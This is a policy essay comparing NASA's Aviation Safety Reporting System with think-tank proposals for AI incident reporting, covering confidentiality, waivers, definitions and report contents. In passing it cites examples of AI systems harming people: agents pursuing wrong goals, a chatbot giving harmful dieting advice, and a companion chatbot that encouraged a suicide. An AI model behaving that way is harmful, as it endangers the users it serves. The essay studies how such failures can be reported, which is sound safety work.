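# Think-tank proposals for an AI incident reporting system modelled on aviation's ASRS

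## How aviation's confidential reporting system works

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a voluntary, confidential program through which pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others in American aviation report mistakes, close calls and unsafe conditions. NASA has run it since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and pays for the program. In exchange for a report, NASA keeps the reporter's name from the FAA, and the FAA waives certain penalties if the reporter broke a rule. Between 2023 and 2025, several policy groups, among them the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London, proposed reporting systems for artificial intelligence and cited aviation as a precedent, though ASRS is only one of aviation's several safety systems.

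The word "incident" means different things in AI policy and aviation. In AI policy, it usually means an event in which an AI system caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a hazard is a condition or capability that could plausibly lead to an incident. In aviation, an incident is something that went wrong short of an accident, and an accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. NASA excludes accidents from ASRS, according to the *Supporting Statement* it filed in 2025 to renew federal approval of its forms. Most of what pilots call incident reports would therefore be near-miss or hazard reports in AI policy terms.

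### The crash of TWA 514 and the handover to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that minimum altitude applied. The aircraft hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning went no further because, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such information to other carriers' pilots.

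NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces the idea of an aviation incident reporting system back to the Second World War and to the 1958 hearings on the law that created the FAA.

After the crash, the FAA quickly set up its own Aviation Safety Reporting Program, which it opened on 30 April 1975 and at first ran itself. On the original form, the FAA offered to forgo disciplinary action over a covered incident if it received the report within five days. The FAA made this offer before NASA became involved, so anyone who wanted leniency had to report the incident directly to the regulator.

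The FAA ran its reporting programme alone for less than four months. On 15 August 1975 it signed an agreement for NASA to receive, process and analyse the raw reports. The FAA's current advisory circular on the scheme, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), gives the reason: NASA's involvement would keep reporters and everyone else involved anonymous, and would bring in more information. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center designed the system to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent, and it opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA's programme still provides the legal framework, and ASRS handles the reports.

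People have long argued about whether immunity or confidentiality does more to encourage reports. In the law-review article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun considered whether immunity is "the vital provision". The history above suggests that the FAA, at least, did not think immunity alone was enough.

### One report, from the cockpit to the database

In July 2024 a copilot at LaGuardia Airport in New York reported that controllers had cleared the plane to cross a runway while another aircraft was landing. Ground control stopped the plane just in time. Ellis and Hicken found this account in two years of ASRS records they reviewed for CNN (*Please do something*, 2026). Because a close call like this leaves no wreckage, other crews may never hear of it unless someone reports it.

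A person reporting to ASRS starts by filling in a form. NASA has separate versions for pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators, and estimates that filling one in takes about 30 minutes. The reporter need not have been at fault, and the FAA also invites reports from people who only observed a situation in which they believe safety was compromised. The main part of the form is an account of what happened, in the reporter's own words.

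Most reports no longer go straight from the pilot to NASA. Many airlines run their own internal safety reporting systems, and NASA lets them forward copies electronically so that staff don't have to write everything twice. NASA estimated that 107,100 of 126,000 ASRS reports (85%) would arrive this way in 2025, with another 18,660 coming through its website and 240 on paper. Some private pilots still report directly, but ASRS now depends for most of its reports on companies that already collect them and agree to pass them on.

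Each report has an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date and time and returns it to the reporter, who keeps it as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The strip protects only the person named on it. Gilbert (2007), in *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*, described captains who filed on behalf of themselves and their first officers. ASRS officials responded that each crew member has to file separately, and that several accounts of one event give a fuller picture.

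Two analysts read every report within five working days. They first look for reports that do not belong in the system. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, both with the names still attached. The analysts also look for anything urgent, which they pass on quickly after removing the identifying details.

NASA employs retired controllers, mechanics, and both active and retired pilots to read the reports, and it bars them from holding a continuing job with the FAA or an airline. They have at least ten years of experience in their field (NASA, 2021). They need that experience to triage reports, since a confused paragraph about a holding pattern may be trivial or may point to a misprinted chart.

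NASA records a broad category for every report it receives and combines reports of the same event into one record. Analysts select only some reports for full analysis, and according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than one report in five enters the database. Analysts apply a standard set of codes to the reports they select and may telephone the reporter to clarify the narrative. They must call before NASA returns the identification strip, because afterwards NASA can no longer identify the reporter.

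De-identification means removing from a report anything that would show who filed it or which organisation it concerns. ASRS also protects the identities of the other parties involved. NASA's analysts decide what to remove case by case, because removing names is often not enough. A rare aircraft type at a small airport on a given date, for example, could identify a crew. The analysts have to remove enough to protect people while keeping enough for readers to learn from the account. After a final check, the record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the paper and electronic originals.

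If a report describes a continuing danger, NASA's analysts send an alert to whoever can fix it, either as an urgent bulletin or as a less urgent "For Your Information" notice. In one 2023 example from NASA's briefing, an airport representative responded to an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles by saying that the markings met the standard but that the airport would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. After another alert, an FAA office confirmed that a published chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for a holding pattern, and arranged a correction. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 250 reports.

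NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter, CALLBACK, which reprints excerpts from reports so other crews can learn from them, and it carries out studies and database searches for the FAA, the NTSB and others. NASA, which runs ASRS, credits it with contributing to the spread of crew resource management, which trains crews to use one another's knowledge and speak up, and to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

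NASA cannot order anyone to act on a report. Its *Program Outputs* describes ASRS as having "no direct operational authority of its own". In the summer of 2025, a pilot wrote to ASRS that controllers at LaGuardia were "pushing the line" and asked someone to do something. On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada plane struck a fire truck that a controller had cleared to cross the runway there, and two pilots died. Ellis and Hicken counted at least a dozen reports about the airport in the two years before the collision. This is not enough to show that a warning was missed, because the reports describe a mixture of problems, regulators had not necessarily verified them, and the CNN account leaves open whether NASA sent out an alert on any of them. Recent reports can also take months to appear in the public database. But a reporting system of this design can do everything its founders asked of it and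 still not remove a hazard if the people with authority do not respond.

### What the FAA promises, exactly

The FAA offers two protections that are often lumped together as ASRS "immunity": a ban on using the report as evidence, which is set by regulation, and a waiver of penalties, which is set by policy.

Section 91.25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.25) forbids the use of ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action within the scope of part 91 of that title, except for information about criminal offences or accidents. The FAA also says in its circular that it will not ask NASA for the reports or for any other information that might reveal who was involved.

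None of this helps a pilot whose violation the FAA discovers by some other route, for instance from a controller. The agency remains free to pursue that case with its own evidence. Here the waiver comes in. The FAA treats the filing of a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude", and although it may still find that the person committed a violation, it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of the person's certificate (in effect, the licence) if four conditions hold:

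1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709 that discloses a lack of qualification or competency.
3. No earlier FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of the aviation statute or regulations during the five years before the event.
4. The person can prove that they completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they became aware of it or should have.

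The returned strip serves as proof for the last condition. On a plain reading of the third condition, a pilot who has received one waiver would not get another for five years, because the FAA may record a violation even when it waives the penalty. Pilots may still file any number of reports.

Someone who reports an accident or a crime loses both anonymity and the waiver, and NASA tells people not to send such reports. If the report describes a deliberate violation that is neither a crime nor an accident, the reporter loses only the waiver. NASA still removes the name, and the FAA still may not use the report. The waiver does not cover air traffic controllers because a separate FAA programme does.

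The waiver covers only the FAA's own sanctions. In the circular, the agency makes no promise about what an employer may do, and it notes that the contents do not have the force of law. The waiver is the better-known half of the bargain, but on paper it is the weaker half because it only states how the regulator intends to act. Its credibility comes largely from the system's record. The FAA says nobody has breached the confidentiality of ASRS while NASA has managed it.

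### How many people use it

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its first days. The annual total fell to 65,656 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and has risen every year since. In 2023, the last full year in NASA's briefing, it reached 106,087, an average of 8,841 a month. The figure of 126,000 for 2025 is a projection from reports received by 1 September, and is at the upper end of what NASA expected. By April 2026 ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. NASA gave the usual monthly intake as more than 10,000, though only 8,846 reports arrived in February.

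Airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the February reports, a little over half. Private and other general-aviation pilots filed 1,418 and flight attendants 1,302. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers filed fewer than 300 each. Reporting is voluntary, so these figures depend on people's habits and incentives as well as the number of dangerous events.

The system is cheap to run by government standards. NASA says the contract for processing reports costs about $3 million a year, nearly all of it for labour, or about $24 a report based on the 2025 estimate. Triage does much to keep the cost low, since most reports get only a quick expert reading and a category.

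### The rest of aviation safety

People often lump ASRS together with separate arrangements such as mandatory reporting, in which the law lists the events that airlines, crews or manufacturers must report to a regulator. The UK has had a mandatory scheme since 1976, the year ASRS opened, and the European Union now requires one under Regulation 376/2014. The consultancy Aerossurance argues in *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* that the United States has no comparable general scheme and that ASRS fills some of the gap. The United States does have narrower reporting duties, and the FAA reminds people in its circular that a report to NASA does not fulfil them.

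Accident investigation is another separate job. The NTSB, like Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), sends investigators after a serious event, gathers physical evidence and publishes a finding that includes the names of the companies involved. It investigated an Alaska Airlines accident that left eight people with minor injuries and endangered all 177 on board. In June 2025 it concluded that four bolts meant to secure a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, had been missing when the airline took delivery of the aircraft. Such an investigation takes a team many months, and the agency can manage a few hundred a year. NASA's analysts take an account from someone who was there, may phone with questions, and compare the account with others, but they don't investigate the event as the NTSB would.

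Flight recorders, or "black boxes", automatically store aircraft data and cockpit sound, which investigators rely on after a crash. A recorder can show that a crew descended too early, while the crew can explain why the clearance seemed to permit it, if they survive and feel able to. NASA makes this case for confidential reporting in its briefing and presents the reports as a complement to data from other monitoring systems.

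Other countries have copied the design. The UK started CHIRP, a confidential programme for reports on human factors in aviation, in 1982, and Canada, Australia, Japan, France and others followed. NASA also runs a similar scheme for American railways. CHIRP shares ASRS's basic idea, but an independent charitable trust operates it, so British reporters deal with neither the regulator nor another arm of government. Britain had already had mandatory occurrence reporting for six years when CHIRP opened, and CHIRP was meant to collect what people would not put in an official notice.

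## The proposals and which part of aviation each one copies

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that AI developers share more information about incidents, three years before the first of the main proposals. The report was written by nearly sixty researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They recognised that developers held back because sharing an incident embarrasses the company, while the lessons benefit everyone else. They suggested that a trusted, neutral third party collect the private details under a non-disclosure agreement and anonymise them. NASA does much the same job for pilots, but the researchers' examples of fields with more mature incident sharing were nuclear power and cybersecurity. A Berkeley study from the same year looked to aviation for lessons in AI safety.

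Aviation soon became a common example, but people copied different parts of it. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, who collected early writing on AI incident reporting in an Effective Altruism Forum post, note that aviation comes up very often. Among the texts they quote, *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner of CSET, 2021) recommended a repository of AI accident reports and gave the NTSB's database as one model. *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) suggested that the government require some AI incident reports, as it does in aviation, and let a regulator keep many of them confidential. Both ideas differ considerably from ASRS. The NTSB's database holds the findings of official investigators, and NASA's researchers designed ASRS so that pilots could report voluntarily and without dealing with the regulator.

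By 2023, AI incident reporting had wide support among people working on AI governance. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) asked whether leading AI companies should report accidents and near misses to state bodies and to each other. Of 51 respondents, 76% strongly agreed and 20% somewhat agreed. These answers left open what sort of system should receive the reports.

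### What each group thought was missing

The public could already look up AI failures online. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting work on what became the AI Incident Database in late 2018, because mature industries such as aviation and nuclear power systematically collect records of their failures. Members of the public send press reports to the database, and editors review and index them. By September 2023 it held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, according to Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. A similar collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository, had more than 1,100 entries. The AI Incident Database was the first AI database inspired by aviation, but it copied little beyond the practice of recording failures. It had no confidential channel and no investigators,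 and contributors could only submit what the press had already reported.

Shrishak (2023), a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, published *How to deal with an AI near-miss* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 2023. He wanted the people who develop, design and deploy AI systems to report near misses, so that others could learn how serious incidents were prevented. He was writing for regulators as much as for developers. He objected that press reports arrive after the harm, and he thought a privately run database lacked the regulatory backing that would give companies a reason to report their own near misses.

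Dixon and Frase, writing for CSET in March 2024, were more worried about incomplete and inconsistent data. The two public databases classify harm differently, which makes their entries hard to compare, and volunteers cannot catch every incident. Frase was on the board of the organisation that oversees one of them, the AI Incident Database. Dixon and Frase found that only China had issued AI rules with reporting provisions. The European Union, Brazil and Canada had drafts, and the United States had no significant legislation in progress. They asked American policymakers for a national framework combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, but left much of the detail to a follow-up paper, which CSET published in 2025.

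*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress establish a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub (AIIRH) by statute. The Federation of American Scientists published it on 25 June 2024 in a series of ideas for AI legislation. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues open with an AI company that finds a dangerous new capability in its model, and ask whether it would tell the world, notify the government in confidence or quietly patch the problem before release. They argue that the incidents in the press are probably a small fraction of the total, and that the existing databases depend on the continued support of the organisations behind them.

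In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) published Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* in the same month. According to Verdict's *New report calls for UK government to implement greater AI safety incident monitoring*, CLTR released it before the July general election in the hope that the next government would act on it. Shaffer Shane addressed the paper to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 of them since 2014. He expected existing regulators to collect some reports but miss new kinds of harm from the most advanced systems, and he did not want ministers to learn of those harms from the news.

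All four proposals criticize relying on the press, but they don't all need the same remedy. Shrishak wants reports of near misses. Dixon and Frase want comparable data about harms across the whole economy. Croxton and colleagues want Congress and federal agencies to hear about dangers that companies currently don't disclose. Shaffer Shane wants a government department to detect problems quickly and respond. Aviation has a different institution, or something close to one, for each of these jobs.

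### Borrowing from ASRS

In his abstract, Shrishak recommends the aviation industry's "voluntary, confidential, and non-punitive approach" as a guide. NASA's researchers built ASRS on those three principles and a fourth, independence. Shrishak also argues for independence, as he wants a trusted third party, not a regulator, to run the database.

The passages that Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote from Shrishak's article show that he followed ASRS closely. The form would be short and simple, the published reports would contain nothing that identifies the reporter, and the reporter would receive limited immunity from fines. The people running the database would issue proof of submission before removing the reporter's details. The reporter could show it to a regulator later, just as a pilot can produce the strip that NASA stamps and returns. Someone with only a general idea of aviation safety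 would probably not have thought of this small administrative detail.

Shrishak also assumes that the law will require companies to report serious incidents elsewhere, and his scheme is meant to collect what that system would miss. This looks slightly more like the British arrangement than the American one, since Britain added CHIRP to an existing mandatory scheme. It also addresses the worry that companies could use voluntary reporting to avoid stricter duties, because those duties would still apply.

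ARI's memo names ASRS. Croxton and colleagues describe their hub as "inspired by" ASRS and by the list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known software flaws. They also briefly mention the Food and Drug Administration's reporting systems. ASRS and the CVE list are awkward to combine because they treat identifying details differently. A CVE entry names the affected product and its versions so that people can tell whether their software has the flaw, while NASA's analysts remove identifying details from ASRS reports.

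The memo draws on ASRS for confidentiality and for its choice of host. Contributors could reveal their identity to the hub's staff and to nobody else. Croxton and colleagues propose housing the hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards but does not enforce rules. They compare NIST's position with NASA's as a neutral third party between pilots and the FAA.

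They turn to cybersecurity, though, to explain why a company would report incidents. Companies disclose software vulnerabilities, they argue, because this builds public trust, earns favour with enforcement agencies and makes everyone safer, and the same should hold for AI. They add that confidentiality should help. They also call for steps to minimise retribution against organisations that voluntarily disclose incidents, since the hub's staff might share these with bodies such as the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. But they don't say what the steps would be, and they propose nothing as definite as the FAA's waiver. Shrishak, writing a year earlier for a general magazine, asks more specifically for limited immunity from fines. The hub proposal may be vague because the FAA can offer pilots relief from fines and suspensions only because it imposes them, and AI developers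 had no American regulator of that kind.

ARI reissued the proposal in January 2025 as a shorter memo. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto keeps ASRS as a model but replaces the CVE list with the National Vulnerability Database, in which NIST's experts analyse the flaws on that list. The change strengthens the case for NIST, because it already runs this similar system. Robusto calls both models "voluntary and confidential systems", which is right for ASRS but hardly fits a database built on a public list of software flaws. In September 2024, a House committee had already approved a bill that would require a report on setting up an AI incident database.

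### Borrowing from the accident investigators

Dixon and Frase looked for lessons in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. Their discussion of transport mostly covers two American agencies, the NTSB and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. They describe how the NTSB receives reports of significant accidents, uses flight recorders and other sensors to help establish the causes, and campaigns for safety improvements that it has no power to impose. NHTSA can impose safety improvements, and in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance.

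Dixon and Frase emphasize the increase in recorded crashes after the order. NHTSA had investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021, and recorded 522 crashes under the order between July 2021 and May 2023. They suggest that mandatory reporting probably contributed to the increase, which seems right. But the two figures don't measure the same thing, because an agency investigates only some of the crashes it hears about. The number of vehicles with driver assistance on the road was also growing.

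ASRS comes up later, in two sentences after a description of NHTSA's website for complaints from drivers. Dixon and Frase call it a voluntary system with an emphasis on human performance, and they list the kinds of people who report to it. They don't mention that NASA runs it, that the reports are confidential or that the FAA waives penalties, which are the features that persuade pilots to report. The paper doesn't mention ASRS again. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents and an AI counterpart to the flight recorder, both of which come from accident investigation.

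The omission affects Dixon and Frase's argument about voluntary reporting, which they judge mainly by American hospitals. New York's mandatory system logged more than 11,000 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a voluntary national scheme recorded fewer than 200 from the state over a similar period. They conclude that voluntary reporting alone is unlikely to give a reliable picture of AI incidents. ASRS, which received more than 100,000 reports in 2023, would have been a good test of that conclusion. The conclusion might well have held, because the number of reports pilots send to NASA doesn't show how many events they left unreported. But the comparison would have shown that a voluntary scheme can attract large numbers of reports when its designers give people good reasons to use it. Dixon and Frase see the voluntary channel mainly as a way to pick up incidents that the mandatory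 rules don't cover, and they say little about incidents that people would rather hide.

Arnold and Toner had already pointed to the NTSB's database in a CSET paper three years earlier. They also suggested keeping sensitive commercial information in accident reports confidential, so their paper came somewhat closer to proposing a protected channel than CSET's later one did.

It is harder to tell which part of aviation CLTR had in mind. In the summary of his paper, Shaffer Shane cites aviation and medicine as safety-critical industries in which authorities collect and investigate incidents, but he doesn't mention ASRS, its British counterpart CHIRP, or any other aviation body. The Guardian's report on the paper named the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) as the model. This is consistent with the summary, because Shaffer Shane recommends that DSIT build the capacity to "monitor, investigate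 and respond to incidents" and wants investigations into the root causes of major ones.

But the AAIB would be an incomplete model for the rest of his plan. He also wants DSIT to track safety problems across many sectors, pick up early warnings of larger harms and perhaps gather all the reports that UK regulators receive, which sounds more like Britain's mandatory occurrence reporting. A separate CLTR paper on AI emergencies also resembles mandatory reporting. The paper calls on the government to require AI companies to report serious incidents so that it can respond quickly, according to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon.

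### Why the choice matters

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, a pilot describes a report they once made to ASRS. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, and the pilot thought they had clearance to enter an area of airspace when the controller had told them to stay out. The mistake had no consequences, so no investigator would have looked into it, and without the pilot's account it would have been hard to learn why it had seemed reasonable at the time. The pilot was willing to explain because the report went to NASA and not to the regulator or an employer. The FAA had recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, a notice from AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots.

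An investigation body finds out why an event happened and tries to stop it happening again. The event is usually public before the investigators arrive. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Annual Safety Review 2024* (2025) carries the motto "Promoting action to prevent reoccurrence" on its cover.

Some AI problems are public but unexplained, while others are known only to the company involved. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association took down Tessa, a chatbot meant to give tips on healthy eating, after reports that it had given advice that could harm the people it was supposed to help. The press covered this and volunteers entered it in the AI Incident Database, so a confidential form would have added little to public knowledge of the failure. Outsiders still didn't know how a tool built for this purpose came to give such advice, and an investigator with access to the company's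 records might have been able to explain it. The AI company in ARI's opening example is in the pilot's position. It has found a dangerous capability before release, and because nobody outside has noticed, an investigation agency would have no reason to contact it.

The division is not strict. Pilots' reports to ASRS often contain an explanation, and Shrishak defends confidentiality partly because it lets reporters say whether they made a mistake. Investigators sometimes uncover earlier near misses, as the NTSB did after the crash of TWA Flight 514. But investigators name the companies involved, which could easily deter someone who would have been willing to report to NASA.

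*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) divides the design of such systems into seven choices: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. ASRS and the NTSB differ on nearly all of them, although both work in aviation and often on the same problems. A proposal that cites aviation only in general terms therefore leaves most of these choices open.

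Another part of aviation, the FAA's voluntary disclosure programmes for airlines, might suit AI companies better than either. ASRS protects individuals, but in AI the party with something to hide will often be a company. According to Stein-Perlman and colleagues, the FAA recognised in the late 1980s that airlines such as Continental would report fewer violations if it fined them for those they had found in their own audits and reported. It then created the disclosure programmes, one of which promises airlines milder enforcement if they report systemic problems. Neither Croxton and colleagues nor Dixon and Frase discuss that programme, although both proposals depend on companies reporting their own failures. However, a company that discloses to the FAA deals directly with its regulator, without a neutral body such as NASA in between, and some critics see these programmes as a sign that the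 industry has captured the agency.

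## What would be reported

NASA accepts ASRS reports from pilots who have broken no rule and hurt nobody, such as one who notices that two charts disagree. It does not want reports of accidents. Much of the work on AI incidents, by contrast, began with harm that had already happened and been reported by journalists. The proposals differ in how far they shift the focus from such harm to the kinds of events ASRS collects, and in how much information they would collect about each event.

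### Harm that has already happened

CSET built a framework for classifying AI harms before it proposed a reporting system. Its *Summary of Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023) defines AI harm as actual or potential harm to an entity, where the harm is directly linked to an AI system. The framework divides harm into tangible harm, such as physical injury or financial loss, and intangible harm, such as a biased decision that treats one group worse than another.

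CSET tells users to write their own version of its framework, specific enough for their data, and leaves severity to a later edition. Its own team applied one such version to nearly 300 cases in the AI Incident Database between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, according to CSET's notes on the project. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses ten types of harm taken from CSET's work and adds a severity scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). These classifications are more useful to researchers who already have an account of a harm than to an engineer deciding whether an odd result is worth reporting.

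In their 2024 paper, Dixon and Frase described an AI incident as an event in which an entity experienced tangible or intangible harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. They left out potential harm, which CSET's framework had included.

In 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president, recommended a pilot system for reporting "adverse AI events" to existing regulators. It would cover only the most concrete and severe events, including deaths, substantial injury or damage, and risks to national security. Dixon and Frase wanted much broader reporting. They objected that many AI systems are general-purpose, so some incidents would fall into gaps between regulators, and that a system confined to tangible harm would miss discriminatory decisions, which they consider common and just as serious.

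The first objection is hard to answer, because it isn't obvious which regulator should have heard about Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot. The second is weaker than it looks, at least as a criticism of a pilot. A death is easy to notice, but bias in a hiring program may show only across thousands of decisions, and a rejected applicant sees just one. Discrimination of this kind may need audits more than incident reports. The better argument against NAIAC's plan is that authorities tend to hear about deaths and major damage anyway. Apart from the national security risks, the pilot would have collected roughly what NASA excludes from ASRS.

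### Near misses, hazards and dangerous capabilities

The most widely borrowed definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, reproduce them. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which an AI system (or several) causes one of the harms below, whether directly or indirectly. The cause may lie in how people developed or used the system, or in a malfunction. The harms are:

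- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same definition except that the system "could plausibly lead to" one of the harms.

The OECD's wording is broader than CSET's of 2024 because it accepts an indirect link between the harm and the system's behaviour, while CSET required a direct one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* mentions a $25.6 million scam that criminals carried out using AI. The OECD would count this as an incident because the system's use led to a loss of property, even though the system may have worked as its makers intended.

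Croxton and colleagues adopt both definitions for AIIRH, "at least initially", because there is no agreed definition of an AI safety incident. The hazard definition matters more to them. Under it, a company could report a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, even if the model is unreleased and nobody has misused it. Because the definition covers a "circumstance" as well as an event, and "development" as well as use, the company in their opening example would clearly have something to report.

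The word "plausibly" is hard to apply. A model that finds flaws in software could plausibly lead to an attack on a power grid, but so could most good programming tools. This matters little in a voluntary system, where a company with doubts can send the report and let NIST's staff judge it, but under a law with penalties, companies would be unsure what they had to report.

In *AI Incidents*, CSET's follow-up paper on what a report should contain, Dixon and Frase (2025) adopt the OECD's wording but separate near misses from hazards, which the OECD groups together. Following draft World Health Organization guidelines on patient safety, they define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of chance or someone's intervention, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. A hazard, such as the release of an untested system to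 the public, is an unsafe condition that has not yet produced an event. Dixon and Frase would require companies to report incidents and near misses but keep hazard reports voluntary, because they fear that a wider duty would overwhelm the system with paperwork.

Dixon and Frase place easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among "hypothetical risks", at the far end of their spectrum from actual harm to remote possibility. Under this split, a company would presumably have to report a near miss if its filter stopped its model from giving a customer working instructions for a pathogen, but not if its own testers found that the model could produce the instructions. Yet the testers' finding is the one ARI most wants the government to hear about, and it may come months earlier.

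Shrishak concentrates on near misses because they offer lessons about prevention. According to Dixon and Frase, near misses often make up most of the incidents that hospital staff report, which suggests that an AI reporting system would have many to collect.

A near miss is harder to recognise in AI than in aviation. When two aircraft pass too close together, it happens at a definite moment and frightens the people aboard. The harms that Shrishak mentions, discrimination and manipulation, build up over many small decisions. A company that tests a recruitment tool, finds that it marks women down and fixes it before launch has had a near miss, but its engineers might just call this testing. A near-miss reporting form for AI would therefore need worked examples like this one, and probably many of them.

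Shaffer Shane approaches the question from the government's side. He lists the kinds of incident that DSIT would otherwise fail to see:

- incidents in highly capable foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products), such as discrimination or agents that pursue the wrong goals;
- failures in the government's own use of AI, for example when a system wrongly withdraws someone's benefits or marks an exam incorrectly;
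- misuse, including detected attempts to spread disinformation or develop biological weapons;
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, such as the system that encouraged a Belgian man to end his life in 2023.

The entries are blind spots, so they overlap (a companion chatbot usually runs on a foundation model) and do not depend on whether anyone was harmed. A company that caught a user trying to design a pathogen would have something to report under the third entry, even if the attempt was nowhere near succeeding. Shaffer Shane asks DSIT to consult regulators and experts on which gaps matter most. He would start with the government's own systems, which he calls "low-hanging fruit". Ministers could do this by extending the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the format in which British public bodies describe the algorithms they use.

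### What CSET would ask

CSET's January 2025 list is the most detailed proposal for what an AI incident report should contain. Dixon and Frase compiled it from databases and documents on AI harm and from reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity, and arranged it under nine headings.

| Component | What the reporter supplies | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Whether harm occurred or nearly occurred | Settling whether the reporting rules apply; learning from near misses what prevented harm |
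| Type of harm | Any of seven: physical, environmental, economic or financial, reputational, public interest, human and fundamental rights, psychological | Comparing effects across many incidents |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors, such as a malfunction or poisoned data; separately, other factors such as weak governance or misuse | Finding root causes; telling intentional harm from unintentional |
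| Severity factors | Whether those affected can recover their former position; how acute the harm was; whether it fell more heavily on some; how many people it reached; how long it lasted; how often it happened; whether people could challenge or opt out of the system's output | Deciding which problems to tackle first; shaping policy |
| Technical information | A system card, a model card and a datasheet, which describe the system, the model and its training data | Supplying details that news reports lack; improving technical standards |
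| Context and circumstances | The system's purpose; the sector; start and end dates; location; the reporter's name, where the rules call for it; safeguards already in place | Showing the conditions around the event and where safeguards fell short |
| Entities and individuals | The provider, operator and deployer; the people affected, and whether they were users | Clarifying how each was connected with the system |
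| Incident response | What the organisation did afterwards, such as shutting the system down | Judging responses and developing good practice |
| Ethical impact | An assessment with a UNESCO tool or the OECD's AI principles | Capturing effects beyond the immediate outcome |

A reporter can quickly give the sector and the date, but the ethical impact assessment is a separate task, and access to the technical documents depends on who is reporting. A developer that has already written a model card can attach it, but a hospital that bought the system may never have seen one. Dixon and Frase recognise that some answers will only emerge later, which is one reason they want an independent agency to investigate.

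The severity factors are also less useful than they could be, because Dixon and Frase don't say how to combine them. They note that cybersecurity has a calculator that scores a software flaw from zero to 10, and they leave an AI equivalent to further research. Without one, two regulators could receive the same seven answers and rank the incident differently.

### The missing story

None of the nine headings is for a plain description of what happened, which is the main part of an ASRS form. A regulator could add open text boxes, which Dixon and Frase suggest combining with multiple-choice questions. But they name an "incident description" as an essential component only in the shortened form for members of the public.

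Dixon and Frase's choice of models may explain this. They mentioned ASRS in 2024, but it was not among the seven reporting systems from other sectors that they compared for the 2025 list. Two of the seven were run by the NTSB, and what they borrowed from transport was the kind of information an accident investigator records.

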